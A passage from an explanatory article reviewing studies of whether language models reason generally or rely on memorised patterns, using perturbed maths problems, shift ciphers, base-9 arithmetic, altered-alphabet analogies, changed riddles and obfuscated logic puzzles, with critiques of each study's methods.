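That doesn't mean larger numbers fully explain the other four. They explain much of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini, where the factor on its odds rose from 0.33 to 0.59 (1 would mean no effect). For Gemma-2b, the factor rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, but this was enough to cross the threshold.

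Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic was not the problem. Gemma2-9b-it got 98.3% of its written calculations right on the new versions, compared with 98.9% on the originals, but small differences add up over several steps. If an answer takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right is 93.4% on the new versions and 95.7% on the originals. That 2.3-point gap would account for less than a third of this model's 7.9-point drop.

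A better check is to have a computer do the arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues asked the eight models to write a short program for each problem, then ran the programs. Phi-2's score had fallen from 60.0% on the old problems to 39.7% on the new ones when it did the arithmetic itself, but it rose from 63.0% to 66.6% when the model wrote programs. So the model with the clearest drop could set up the new problems as well as the old ones, and most of its trouble was with calculating the answers.

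Two other models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, which was trained for mathematics, failed differently. Their scores dropped significantly only when the prompt used the standard worked examples, and larger numbers did not explain the drop. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except that the two models were repeating learnt patterns, though they concede that the models may just be very sensitive to prompt format.

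All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion weights and date from 2024 or earlier. The effect seems smaller in later models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost only 1.3 points in Kutakh's test.

### Five smaller kiwis

The most striking results came from a version called NoOp ("no operation"), in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause meant to have no effect on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The task is to find how many kiwis he has. The smaller ones still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted them and answered 185.

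| Model (2024) | Without the clause | With the clause | Drop in points | Drop as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 | 17% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 | 34% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 | 66% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 | 78% |

The paper's often-quoted drop of "up to 65%" is in percentage points and seems to be the fall in Phi-3-mini's score from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test.

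Sampling error can't explain drops of this size. Ivanova and colleagues, who were sceptical about the rest of the study, found that every model did significantly worse on NoOp.

Whether the drops show a failure to reason depends on the added clauses, and the published examples vary in quality. In one, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the question asks how much he should pay now if prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is clearly wrong. Another example asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The official answer is $60, but the models left out the donated items and got $39. A careful reader could hesitate over this question, because "if" makes the donation sound like a condition.

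The team also tried two ways of helping the models. In one experiment, the eight worked examples in the prompt were versions of the same question without the extra clause, so the model only had to follow the same steps with new numbers. In the other, they were different questions with irrelevant clauses that the solutions didn't use. Neither kind of help restored the scores of Llama-3-8B or Phi-3, although the first did help some weaker models. This counts against ambiguity as a full explanation, because a solver who was merely unsure whether such clauses mattered could have learnt from the second set of examples that they didn't.

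### Auditing the clauses

An informal replication in 2026 tested the ambiguity explanation. Apple had not released the NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then classified each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and only 117 (12%) were classified as irrelevant.

With all 945 questions, the large drop reappeared. With the 117 that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0 to 2 percentage points lower, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o's result is the most important because the same model did badly in the original test, so progress since 2024 can't explain its recovery.

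In one rejected clause, officials later review three of a player's baskets and count them as two-pointers. This changes the total, so a model is right to use it. If many of Apple's clauses were like this, the original test marked sensible answers as wrong.

The reply has weaknesses too. A language model wrote its clauses, which may differ from Apple's. Claude Opus 4.6, the second auditor, passed 36% of the clauses, three times as many as GPT-5.5. The two auditors agreed only weakly, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

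The sample is small but large enough to detect a drop of 30 points, though it could miss one of 3, because a score of 95% on 117 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The drops were also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set of clauses that Opus had passed.

A more serious worry is that the audit may have kept the easy questions. The clauses that passed include a remark that some of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls, which few solvers would be tempted to use in a calculation. Those rejected as ambiguous include a remark that an item was on sale for €12 last month, which is very similar to the clause about last year's prices that o1-preview got wrong even though it was not ambiguous. Language models may tend to call a clause ambiguous when they also tend to misuse it. If so, removing the ambiguous clauses also removes the evidence of failure.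 Human judges could settle this by marking the clauses without seeing any model's answers.

The audit and the original interpretation are also partly compatible. School problems rarely mention a number that the solution doesn't need, so using every number usually works. Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves suggest that models subtract the small kiwis because their training problems contained only necessary information. The subtraction is a reasonable guess about what the questioner wants, even though it gives the wrong answer, and it also relies on a regularity in the training data.

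### Rewording harder problems

GSM8K is now too easy to separate the best models, so later tests apply similar changes to competition problems. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) had language models rewrite each of 130 high-school competition-level problems four times. The rewrites changed the story and the names of the unknowns but were meant to keep the same numbers and answer, so that larger numbers would not make the problems harder.

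| Model | Original | Reworded | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.7% | 96.9% | −0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 96.4% | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 84.8% | −4.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.6% | 82.5% | −2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.4% | 48.9% | −9.6 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 75.4% | 63.8% | −11.5 |

Of the 34 models, 28 scored lower on the reworded problems. The two largest drops came from models with about 1.5 billion weights. GPT-5's drop was equivalent to one problem out of 130. QwQ-32B had failed most of the renamed block puzzles, but it lost only about 2 points here, where the rewording replaced one everyday story with another.

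The rewording itself may have caused some of the drops. In the published example, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on $4x$ more dogs or if $x$ of Nate's dogs moved to Denali. The answer is 5, since both changes make the ratio 3 to 1. In the new version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio of her first editions to his signed copies would be the same if she gained $4y$ more first editions or if Bob gave her $y$ of his signed copies. But a signed copy needn't be a first edition, so Bob's books may not add to Alice's count. If they don't, the right answer is 8, because (16 + 32)/12 and 16/(12 − 8) both equal 4. The official answer is still 5. Kirtane and colleagues checked the rewritten problems by hand, but they still used this ambiguous one as their illustration.

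*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) applies the template method to olympiad problems. The team is organising a competition around 180 such problems, half of them previously unpublished. Entrants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and must predict from the model's internal workings whether it will also solve most of the changed versions. The organisers report that such versions can systematically mislead strong models, including GPT 5.2 and versions of Qwen and Gemini Pro. These failures seem partly predictable from a model's internal workings. In a first trial on one 8-billion-weight model, a simple classifier that used signals of the model's confidence predicted the outcome correctly 69% of the time (±10 points), compared with 50% for guessing.

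Olympiad templates are also harder to get right than school ones. In the example that Štefánik and colleagues print, a triangle has variable side lengths, and the solver must express the length of a certain segment as a fraction $m/n$ in lowest terms and give $m + n$. A short program computes the answer for each choice of sides, but it considers only denominators below 1,000. With sides BC = 25, CA = 31 and AB = 8, which the stated constraints allow, the segment is 40,000/29,469 long and the answer should be 69,469. The program can't return that number, so unless the organisers exclude such cases, it would mark a correct answer wrong.

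## Rare ciphers, unusual number bases and reordered alphabets

The new versions in GSM-Symbolic had larger numbers than the originals, so they were harder as well as less familiar. Shift ciphers make it easier to separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity. A shift cipher encodes a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. To decode it, one moves every letter back the same number of places.

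A shift of 13 turns LAMP into YNZC, and a shift of 2 turns it into NCOR. Moving each letter back by the shift, and continuing from A to Z where necessary, recovers the word in both cases. This procedure needs only the alphabet and the size of the shift. If either shift is easier, it should be 2, which takes less counting.

On the web, a shift of 13 letters is about 60 times as common as a shift of 2, because people in online forums use it to hide spoilers and the answers to puzzles. Someone who sees it often enough can memorise which letter stands for which (A for N, B for O and so on) instead of counting through the alphabet. That person could decode any new message with a shift of 13 and still be unable to decode a shift of 2. So to find out whether a model has learned the general procedure, a tester has to vary the shift as well as the message.

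### Common and rare versions of a task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 ordinary sentences, each encoded with all 25 possible alphabet shifts. Each prompt named the shift and showed one example sentence with its coded form. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% at every other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2.

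Intrinsic difficulty can't explain why a shift of 2 should be so much harder than a shift of 1 or 3. Frequency can, because 1, 3 and 13 are the three most common shifts in a large sample of web text. Writers use a shift of 1 as the simplest example of a cipher, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. The frequencies don't match GPT-4's results perfectly, since 13 is by far the most common of the three but GPT-4 did worse on it than on 1 or 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents from their sample, but outsiders can't check this.

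The same pattern appeared in other tasks. The team paired a common version of each with a rare one that seemed no more complex:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Apply a formula | $\frac{9}{5}x + 32$ (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | $\frac{7}{5}x + 31$ | 0% |
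| Disguise a sentence | Pig Latin, which adds "ay" to words | 39% | An invented version that adds "uv" | 13% |

To check whether reverse order is simply harder, the team also had GPT-4 sort numbers. Web text mentions descending order about as often as ascending order, and GPT-4's scores on the two were 80% and 82%. So working backwards wasn't a problem in general, although it may still be harder with the alphabet, which people, too, learn in one direction.

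McCoy and colleagues asked the models to answer without written working. They defend this by saying they claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that the models can't do them. That is fair, but the scores near zero don't show what GPT-4 could have done if it had written out its working.

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to five models. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had a more general method than GPT-4 did. Its accuracy still rose sharply at a shift of 13.

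### Likely and unlikely answers

GPT-4 decoded sentences much more accurately when they were likely ones, although a coded sentence has only one correct decoding, likely or not. With a shift of 13, the model decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences but only 13% of sentences with substituted and shuffled words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an answer given the coded text:

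$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{code}) \propto P(\text{code} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the answer fits the code, and the second how likely the answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. But if a model is slightly unsure of its decoding, the second factor can change its answer. One test sentence ended with "a bridge of their owl". If "owl" fits the code 20 times as well as "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as likely in that position, then the product of the two factors is 50 times as large for "own". GPT-4 answered "own". In sentences altered like this, it gave the likely word more often than the correct one.

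When a model can hardly decode the text, the second factor alone should determine the output. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 turned a sentence about a professor who founded a newspaper into the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". A model that only made counting errors would have produced misspelt words.

Relying on likelihood isn't in itself a failure to generalise. People do it when they read bad handwriting, and it usually helps. The effect shows that GPT-4's decoding was unreliable enough for guessing to matter. The near-total failure at a shift of 2 is better evidence that, without written working, GPT-4 had no procedure that covered all shifts.

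### Decoding one letter at a time

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to decode single words by writing out one letter at a time. The words ranged from common ones like "mariner" to nonsense like "xcbrouw". All had seven letters and two tokens, so that differences in tokenisation would not affect the comparison.

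The team wanted to separate the effects of likely answers, memorisation and mistakes in counting. If likelihood matters, accuracy should be higher for common words than for nonsense. If memorisation matters, accuracy should peak at a shift of 13. If models count through the alphabet and sometimes make mistakes, accuracy should fall as the distance grows. The distance for a shift of $n$ is the smaller of $n$ and $26 - n$, since going back 25 places is the same as going forward 1. It is greatest at 13, so the memorisation and counting explanations lead to opposite predictions for that shift.

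GPT-4's results showed all three effects, and the other models showed similar trends. GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, with a spike at 13. Each effect was significant in a statistical model that estimated them together.

Some errors also look like those of a system that counts. A shift of 23 can be undone by going back 23 places or forward 3, but GPT-4 sometimes went back 3. Recalling a memorised table wouldn't normally produce this error in direction.

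GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts without written working, and its accuracy averaged 32% across the shifts with it. It was almost perfect on the same problem with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic that the cipher requires but didn't apply it reliably to letters.

Prabhakar and colleagues also compared the letters in GPT-4's working with its final answers. These are the results for 100 words of each kind:

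| Shift and type of word | Working correct | Answer correct | Answer correct despite wrong working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, common words | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| 4, nonsense | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| 13, common words | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| 13, nonsense | 16 | 26 | 19 |

GPT-4 worked out the individual letters correctly about as often for nonsense as for common words, so the likelihood of the word mattered mostly when GPT-4 put the letters together. It could correct a wrong letter or two in a common word, but the same tendency led to errors with nonsense. At a shift of 4, GPT-4 worked out the right letters for 21 nonsense words and then gave the wrong answer for 14 of them.

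At a shift of 13, GPT-4 gave more correct answers than at a shift of 4, even though its working was correct less often. In 19 cases at a shift of 13, but only one at a shift of 4, it wrote the wrong letters and then gave exactly the right nonsense word, which it could hardly have guessed. According to the team, GPT-4 had memorised the shift-13 cipher, so it could also go directly from the coded word to the answer. The peak at 13 therefore seems to come from memory, while the results at rare shifts reflect an error-prone version of the general procedure.

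### How much of the pattern remained in o1

OpenAI's o1-preview did far better on the rare tasks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that it formed 99.9% of acronyms correctly when using the second letter of each word, compared with 3% for GPT-4, and 100% when using the first. In all five pairs of tasks, o1-preview scored about the same on the common and rare versions.

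Differences can be hard to see when scores are this close to 100%, so the team made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1-preview lists in which every word began with "i", so it had to compare later letters. It sorted these lists substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse order. They also gave it less likely sentences to decode, and it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. With the most likely sentences, it did equally well with both shifts.

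The likelihood of the answer still had a large effect. On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

The model also wrote far more hidden working for the rare cipher and for acronyms from second letters, even where its accuracy was practically the same. In the other three pairs, the amount of working hardly differed. Gemini 3.1 Pro similarly wrote longer working on renamed planning problems. These results suggest that a model can need more working on an unfamiliar version without getting many more answers wrong.

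These results strongly suggest that a model can do such tasks in more than just their common versions. The remaining differences are what we would expect if the model uses a general procedure that sometimes fails and also benefits from memorisation in common cases. The 47% is harder to interpret. o1-preview may have decoded the strange sentences wrongly, or decoded them correctly and then changed them into something more sensible. The team couldn't tell which, because OpenAI showed users only the length of the model's working.

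o1-preview is itself now two years old, and GPT-4 is older still. Their scores are evidence about how training shaped those models, and shouldn't be taken as a measure of what current ones can do.

### Addition in base 9 and other changed rules

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of rarity by changing the rule of a familiar task. For example, adding 57 and 68 in base 9 follows the same procedure as in base 10, except that one carries at nine instead of ten. In the units column, 7 + 8 makes fifteen, which is one nine and six left over, so one writes 6 and carries 1. In the next column, 5 + 6 + 1 makes twelve, which is one nine and three left over. The answer is 136, whereas in base 10 it would be 125.

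The team built 11 pairs of tasks like this, each with a default and a counterfactual version. They also used much simpler questions to check that the models had understood the new rule. The table shows GPT-4's results on five of the pairs when it was prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version | Check of the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
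| Working out a program's result | List positions start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Giving the coordinates of objects | Compass turned by 180° | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

Half of the 400 openings in the chess test were legal, so guessing would score about 50%, and GPT-4's 53.6% is within the range of chance. It could not use the new arrangement to judge moves, even though it always named the right starting squares for the knights and bishops.

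As with the ciphers, a format's frequency explains some differences in accuracy that its difficulty can't. Without written working, GPT-4 got 82.3% of sums right in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use. It got only 23.4% right in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11, which hardly anyone uses, though base 9 can't be much harder than base 8. Likewise, GPT-4 scored 71% on coordinates when only north and south were swapped. Some plotting software measures downwards from the top, so the model had probably seen that arrangement.

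Accuracy did not always drop. Google's PaLM-2 placed objects correctly in 84% of cases with the usual compass and in 91% with the compass turned by 180°. Wu and colleagues think the models may have become familiar with different conditions because they trained on different data.

With 16 worked examples, GPT-4's score on two-digit addition in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. There are 5,184 such sums in base 9, so the examples can't have supplied the answers. GPT-4 must already have had most of the procedure, and the examples got it to use that procedure more reliably. Wu and colleagues emphasise the remaining gap between the two bases, which had nearly stopped shrinking as they added examples. The improvement and the gap both fit their conclusion that reasoning and recitation coexist in the same model.

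All these studies estimate how common a task was from samples of web text or from general knowledge. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion weights and a searchable training corpus. The model scored 82.0% on school mathematics problems and 25.6% on less typical versions of them. But these versions included longer numbers and decimals as well as base 2, so much of the drop may come from harder arithmetic.

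Another of their tasks, capitalising book titles, showed the opposite pattern. When OLMo wrote out its working, it capitalised 26.7% of titles correctly in the usual style and 53.1% in a rare style that capitalises the last word. When it answered directly, it scored 87.5% in the usual style and 47.8% in the rare one. Writing out the working apparently interfered with capitalisation that the model could simply recall.

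### Analogies in a reordered alphabet

The studies so far have not settled how people would cope with the same changes. Wu and colleagues hypothesised that people could adapt given enough time. In a dispute about letter puzzles, both sides compared models with people.

In a typical puzzle, abcd changes to abce, and the solver must work out how ijkl should change. Most people answer ijkm, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve such puzzles, along with three other kinds of analogy problem, without any training on them. They concluded that analogical reasoning had emerged in large language models.

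Success with the normal alphabet doesn't by itself show that a model can generalise, because a model that has read the alphabet thousands of times may continue a sequence of letters without working out a rule that it could apply elsewhere. Damian Hodel and Jevin West raised this objection in *Response* (2023). They gave GPT-3 and human volunteers puzzles based on altered alphabets, which were less likely to be in the training data, and used the human results to confirm that the puzzles were sensible. They argued that a model with a general ability should do about equally well whatever the alphabet, and concluded that the original claim of such an ability might not hold up.

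Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then ran a larger comparison. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* describes one of their alphabets, in which only b and u swap places. If qrst must change in the same way as abcd did in the original puzzle, the answer is qrsb, because b now comes after t. A model that answers qrsu is using the usual order. People did well with both the normal and the altered alphabets, while every GPT model they tested did worse when the alphabet changed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell also used alphabets made of symbols and added comprehension checks like those of Wu and colleagues.

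The human results show that the new puzzles aren't too hard or confusing for people to solve, and that the models depended on the familiar alphabet in a way that people did not. But solving the puzzle takes two abilities, seeing that the last letter moves on by one and finding the next letter in an unfamiliar list, and a low total score doesn't show which of these the models lacked.

Webb and colleagues argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models had trouble with counting positions in a list, not with seeing analogies. GPT-4 did much worse than people on a shuffled alphabet, but when it could write and run its own short programs, the difference was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.496). This doesn't prove that the two were equal, but GPT-4 had clearly recovered most of what it had lost. It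 used the programs only to find the position of each letter.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule, since the program didn't solve the analogy and the model must have done so. However, the program also removed much of what made the puzzle unfamiliar. Once letters are replaced by their positions, qrst in the puzzle above becomes 17, 18, 19, 20, and the model has to turn 20 into 21, the position of b. Counting upwards in whole numbers is very common in training data. Prabhakar and colleagues had a similar result with ciphers, where GPT-4 was nearly perfect once numbers replaced the letters.

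GPT-4's skill did not carry over to a new alphabet without help, as Lewis and Mitchell argued, but Webb and colleagues were right that this did not show an inability to reason by analogy. People in these experiments could both look up letters in the new alphabet and solve the analogies. Whether a model that needs a program for the lookup has the general ability depends on whether the lookup counts as part of that ability.

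Counting and familiarity are also less separate than the reply implies. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the letters or words in lists. Its accuracy was more closely related to how often each number appears in web text than to the length of the list. In one example, it counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29.

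## Riddles and logic puzzles, rewritten or quietly changed

In the cipher and base-9 tests, the researchers told the model which rule to use. A tester can also change a famous puzzle without saying so, leaving the solver to notice. The usual answer is then wrong, whereas it would still be right if the puzzle had only been obfuscated.

An old river-crossing puzzle shows the difference. A farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of the three. Without him there, the wolf eats the goat and the goat eats the cabbage. He needs at least seven crossings. He takes the goat over, returns alone, takes the wolf over, brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over, returns alone and takes the goat over again.

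If all three can safely stay together, five crossings are enough, three with a load and two back alone. A model that still answers "seven" has probably retrieved the original solution. The tester has to ask for the smallest number of crossings, because the original solution still gets everything across.

In an obfuscated version, a courier might have to move three drums through a tunnel one at a time, where the second drum reacts with either of the others if he leaves them alone together. The answer is still seven one-way trips.

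### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the trick was no longer needed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The trick is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday.

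The team gave both versions of every riddle to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers and agreed closely with a human grader on a sample of 240. The main results use a lenient answer key, which accepts some far-fetched solutions if they work, such as a horse named Sunday that leaves on a Monday. The team also recruited 100 adults at Princeton University, who each answered three genuine and three altered riddles on paper with no time limit.

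To test for memorisation, the team showed each model the first 40% of the words in each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The table shows the share of riddles each model completed almost exactly.

| Solver | Riddles completed almost exactly | Genuine riddles solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
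| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| All nine models | | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles, although these are easier when taken at face value. In 90.8% of their errors, the models treated the riddle as a trick question.

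Models that completed more riddles also solved more of the genuine ones, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean identical rankings). But there were only nine models, and stronger models may simply be better at both remembering text and solving riddles. A second analysis is more convincing because it compared recall and accuracy riddle by riddle, allowing for differences between models and between riddles. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher, but its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. General ability can't easily explain why better recall was linked to better results on one version and worse results on the other.

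The effect is modest, however. It would lower a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle to 43%, whereas the average gap between the two versions is 34 percentage points. The models may have memorised more than they can recite, since a model can learn the answer to a riddle without learning the riddle's exact words. Qwen, for example, completed only one riddle almost exactly but closely paraphrased many others.

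Remembering a riddle doesn't always lead a model to misapply it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same share of riddles, but Gemini solved 86.0% of the altered versions and Claude only 34.6%. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used a thinking mode. They switched it off for Qwen and left the other models on their default settings. The scores therefore reflect more or less immediate answers, and the experiment didn't test how much a thinking mode would have helped Claude.

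### Do people also answer from habit?

One reply is that these mistakes are reasonable, because riddles on the internet nearly always have a trick. A model may be right to answer as if there is one, much as it may treat every number in a school problem as relevant. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this could be good statistical guesswork, but argue that the model still hasn't checked whether the given question needs a trick.

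Another reply is that people do the same, either answering a familiar question from habit or assuming that an odd detail is a misprint. People solved 80.5% of the altered riddles and looked for a trick in only 11.6%, which at first sight seems to refute this. The results at least show that the altered questions make sense and that "How is this possible?" doesn't by itself lead a reader to look for a trick.

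But most of the participants probably had no habit to overcome. They solved only about half of the genuine riddles, or 36.7% counting only the standard answers. The team also excluded 8 of the 600 answers because they came from people who already knew the riddle, and those were the cases in which habit could have misled someone. The experiment therefore compares models that knew many of the riddles with people who mostly didn't. A fairer test would teach people the originals first and give them the altered versions some weeks later.

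The misprint explanation has the same problem, since only someone who knows the original can suspect a misprint. It is plausible for the cowboy riddle, where a single word changed, but much less so for "I have branches, but no fruit, trunk, or leaves", which the team turned into a description of something that has all four. A model that answers "a bank" to the new version has ignored most of the sentence. Scores for individual riddles would show whether the models failed mainly where the change was small, but the paper's tables give only totals for each model.

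### Rewritten questions that no longer mean the same

*LogiQAte*, the set of obfuscated questions in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, has four kinds of task. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after rewriting, when the prompts included no worked examples. For family relations, it uses the harder of two rewritten versions.

| Task | Rewriting | GPT-5 | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
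|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical conclusions (272 questions) | Double negatives and similar constructions | 98% → 56% | 92% → 68% | 82% → 69% |
| Family relations (300) | Longer chains of relatives | 52% → 45% | 69% → 41% | 49% → 21% |
| Number series (284) | Planet names or codes in place of numbers | 77% → 60% | 60% → 57% | 28% → 6% |
| Directions (252) | Detours that cancel out | 64% → 44% | 62% → 45% | 29% → 17% |

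On average across the tasks, GPT-5 lost 27% of its original score, o4-mini 21% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 48%. Two human evaluators averaged up to 99% on both versions. The team concludes that current models don't understand the questions deeply.

That conclusion requires the two versions of each puzzle to have the same answer, and some pairs don't. The paper illustrates its method by rewriting "A is the brother of B" as "A is the husband of B's sister-in-law". But B's sister-in-law may be the sister of B's wife, in which case her husband is not B's brother.

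The paper also prints four of GPT-5's supposed errors with the model's explanations. In three of them, GPT-5's answer fits the rewritten text better than the official answer does:

- In the original of one question, any game that sells over a million copies enters a Top 10 list. The rewritten version makes those sales "a necessity for it not to be excluded from the Top 10 list". Sales that were enough to get a game onto the list are now only a requirement, so GPT-5 answered that a game with such sales need not be on it. The paper blames the model for reversing the rule.
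- In another, V points to a boy who is the son of the only son of V's grandfather, which makes him V's brother. The rewriting turns him into the son of the only son of "my great-grandfather's only grandson". That adds a generation. GPT-5 answered that he was V's son. He could be a nephew if V is a woman, but he can't be a brother.
- In the third, two men set off in opposite directions and turn after every kilometre, one always left and the other always right. They meet after 3 km. The rewritten story adds dogs, a pond and a milkman but leaves out the opposite directions. GPT-5 assumed that both men started facing north and correctly worked out 4 km.

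The fourth is a real mistake. GPT-5 had to fill a gap in a number series. It worked out the missing number, 31, but answered with the number that would follow the end of the series.

Four examples are too few to tell how many of the 1,108 questions are faulty, but the scores for logical conclusions are also suspicious. Of the ten models in the paper's tables, GPT-5 did best on the original questions and worst on the rewritten ones, behind much smaller models. This could happen if the rewriting often changed the logic, because a model that followed the new text exactly would lose more marks than one that guessed what the writer meant.

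Two students checked each pair and agreed closely, but they could have missed the same mistakes. The team also used a theorem-proving program for logical conclusions. It can prove that two formulas are equivalent, but not that an English sentence expresses the formula.

Even a correct rewrite often makes the task longer. For example, a walk of 5 km north and 3 km east becomes six stretches with the same end point, which gives any solver more chances to make a mistake.

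The paper also infers from a test on Llama 3.1 8B that obfuscation makes a model rely more on memory. A method for detecting whether a text was in the model's training data gave stronger signals for the rewritten questions than for the originals, reaching 82% for one group of family puzzles, where 50% is chance. But the rewritten questions were new, so the model can't have memorised them. The detector was more likely responding to something in their wording.

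### The zebra puzzle without the zebra

Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, obfuscated two famous logic-grid puzzles, the Einstein puzzle and the zebra puzzle. In both, five people live in a row of five houses, and each has a nationality, a house colour, a drink, a pet and a brand of tobacco. About 15 clues, such as "The Norwegian lives next to the blue house", determine the position of everything. Solutions to both are easy to find on the web.

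The researchers replaced between one and five of the puzzle's five categories. When they replaced all five, nationalities might become kinds of music and house colours might become vehicles, so the Norwegian becomes a fan of folk music and the blue house becomes a motorbike. They scored each answer by the share of the grid's 25 cells that were correct. Random placement would score 20%.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini filled in the original Einstein puzzle almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell to close to 20% when all five categories were replaced. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the test, still did well with two categories replaced but got worse with more. On the zebra puzzle, only R1 ever scored significantly above chance with more than two categories replaced, and its results were erratic.

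R1's mistakes are better evidence of recall than its score is. When only some categories were new, it filled in the unchanged rows perfectly and made mistakes only in the replaced ones. Recalling the published grid would produce this pattern, whereas working out the whole puzzle would be unlikely to, because the clues link the rows to each other.

Beyer and Reed also generated 4,250 new puzzles of various sizes. The best model tested on these, Llama 3.3 70B, filled in 34% of the cells in five-by-five grids. The open models did about as well on the obfuscated famous puzzles as on new ones of the same size. This suggests that obfuscation kept these models from using remembered solutions, so they had to rely on their limited ability to solve new puzzles. When asked for the position of one item at a time, the models could generally place items that needed one or two steps of reasoning, but began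 to fail when three were needed.

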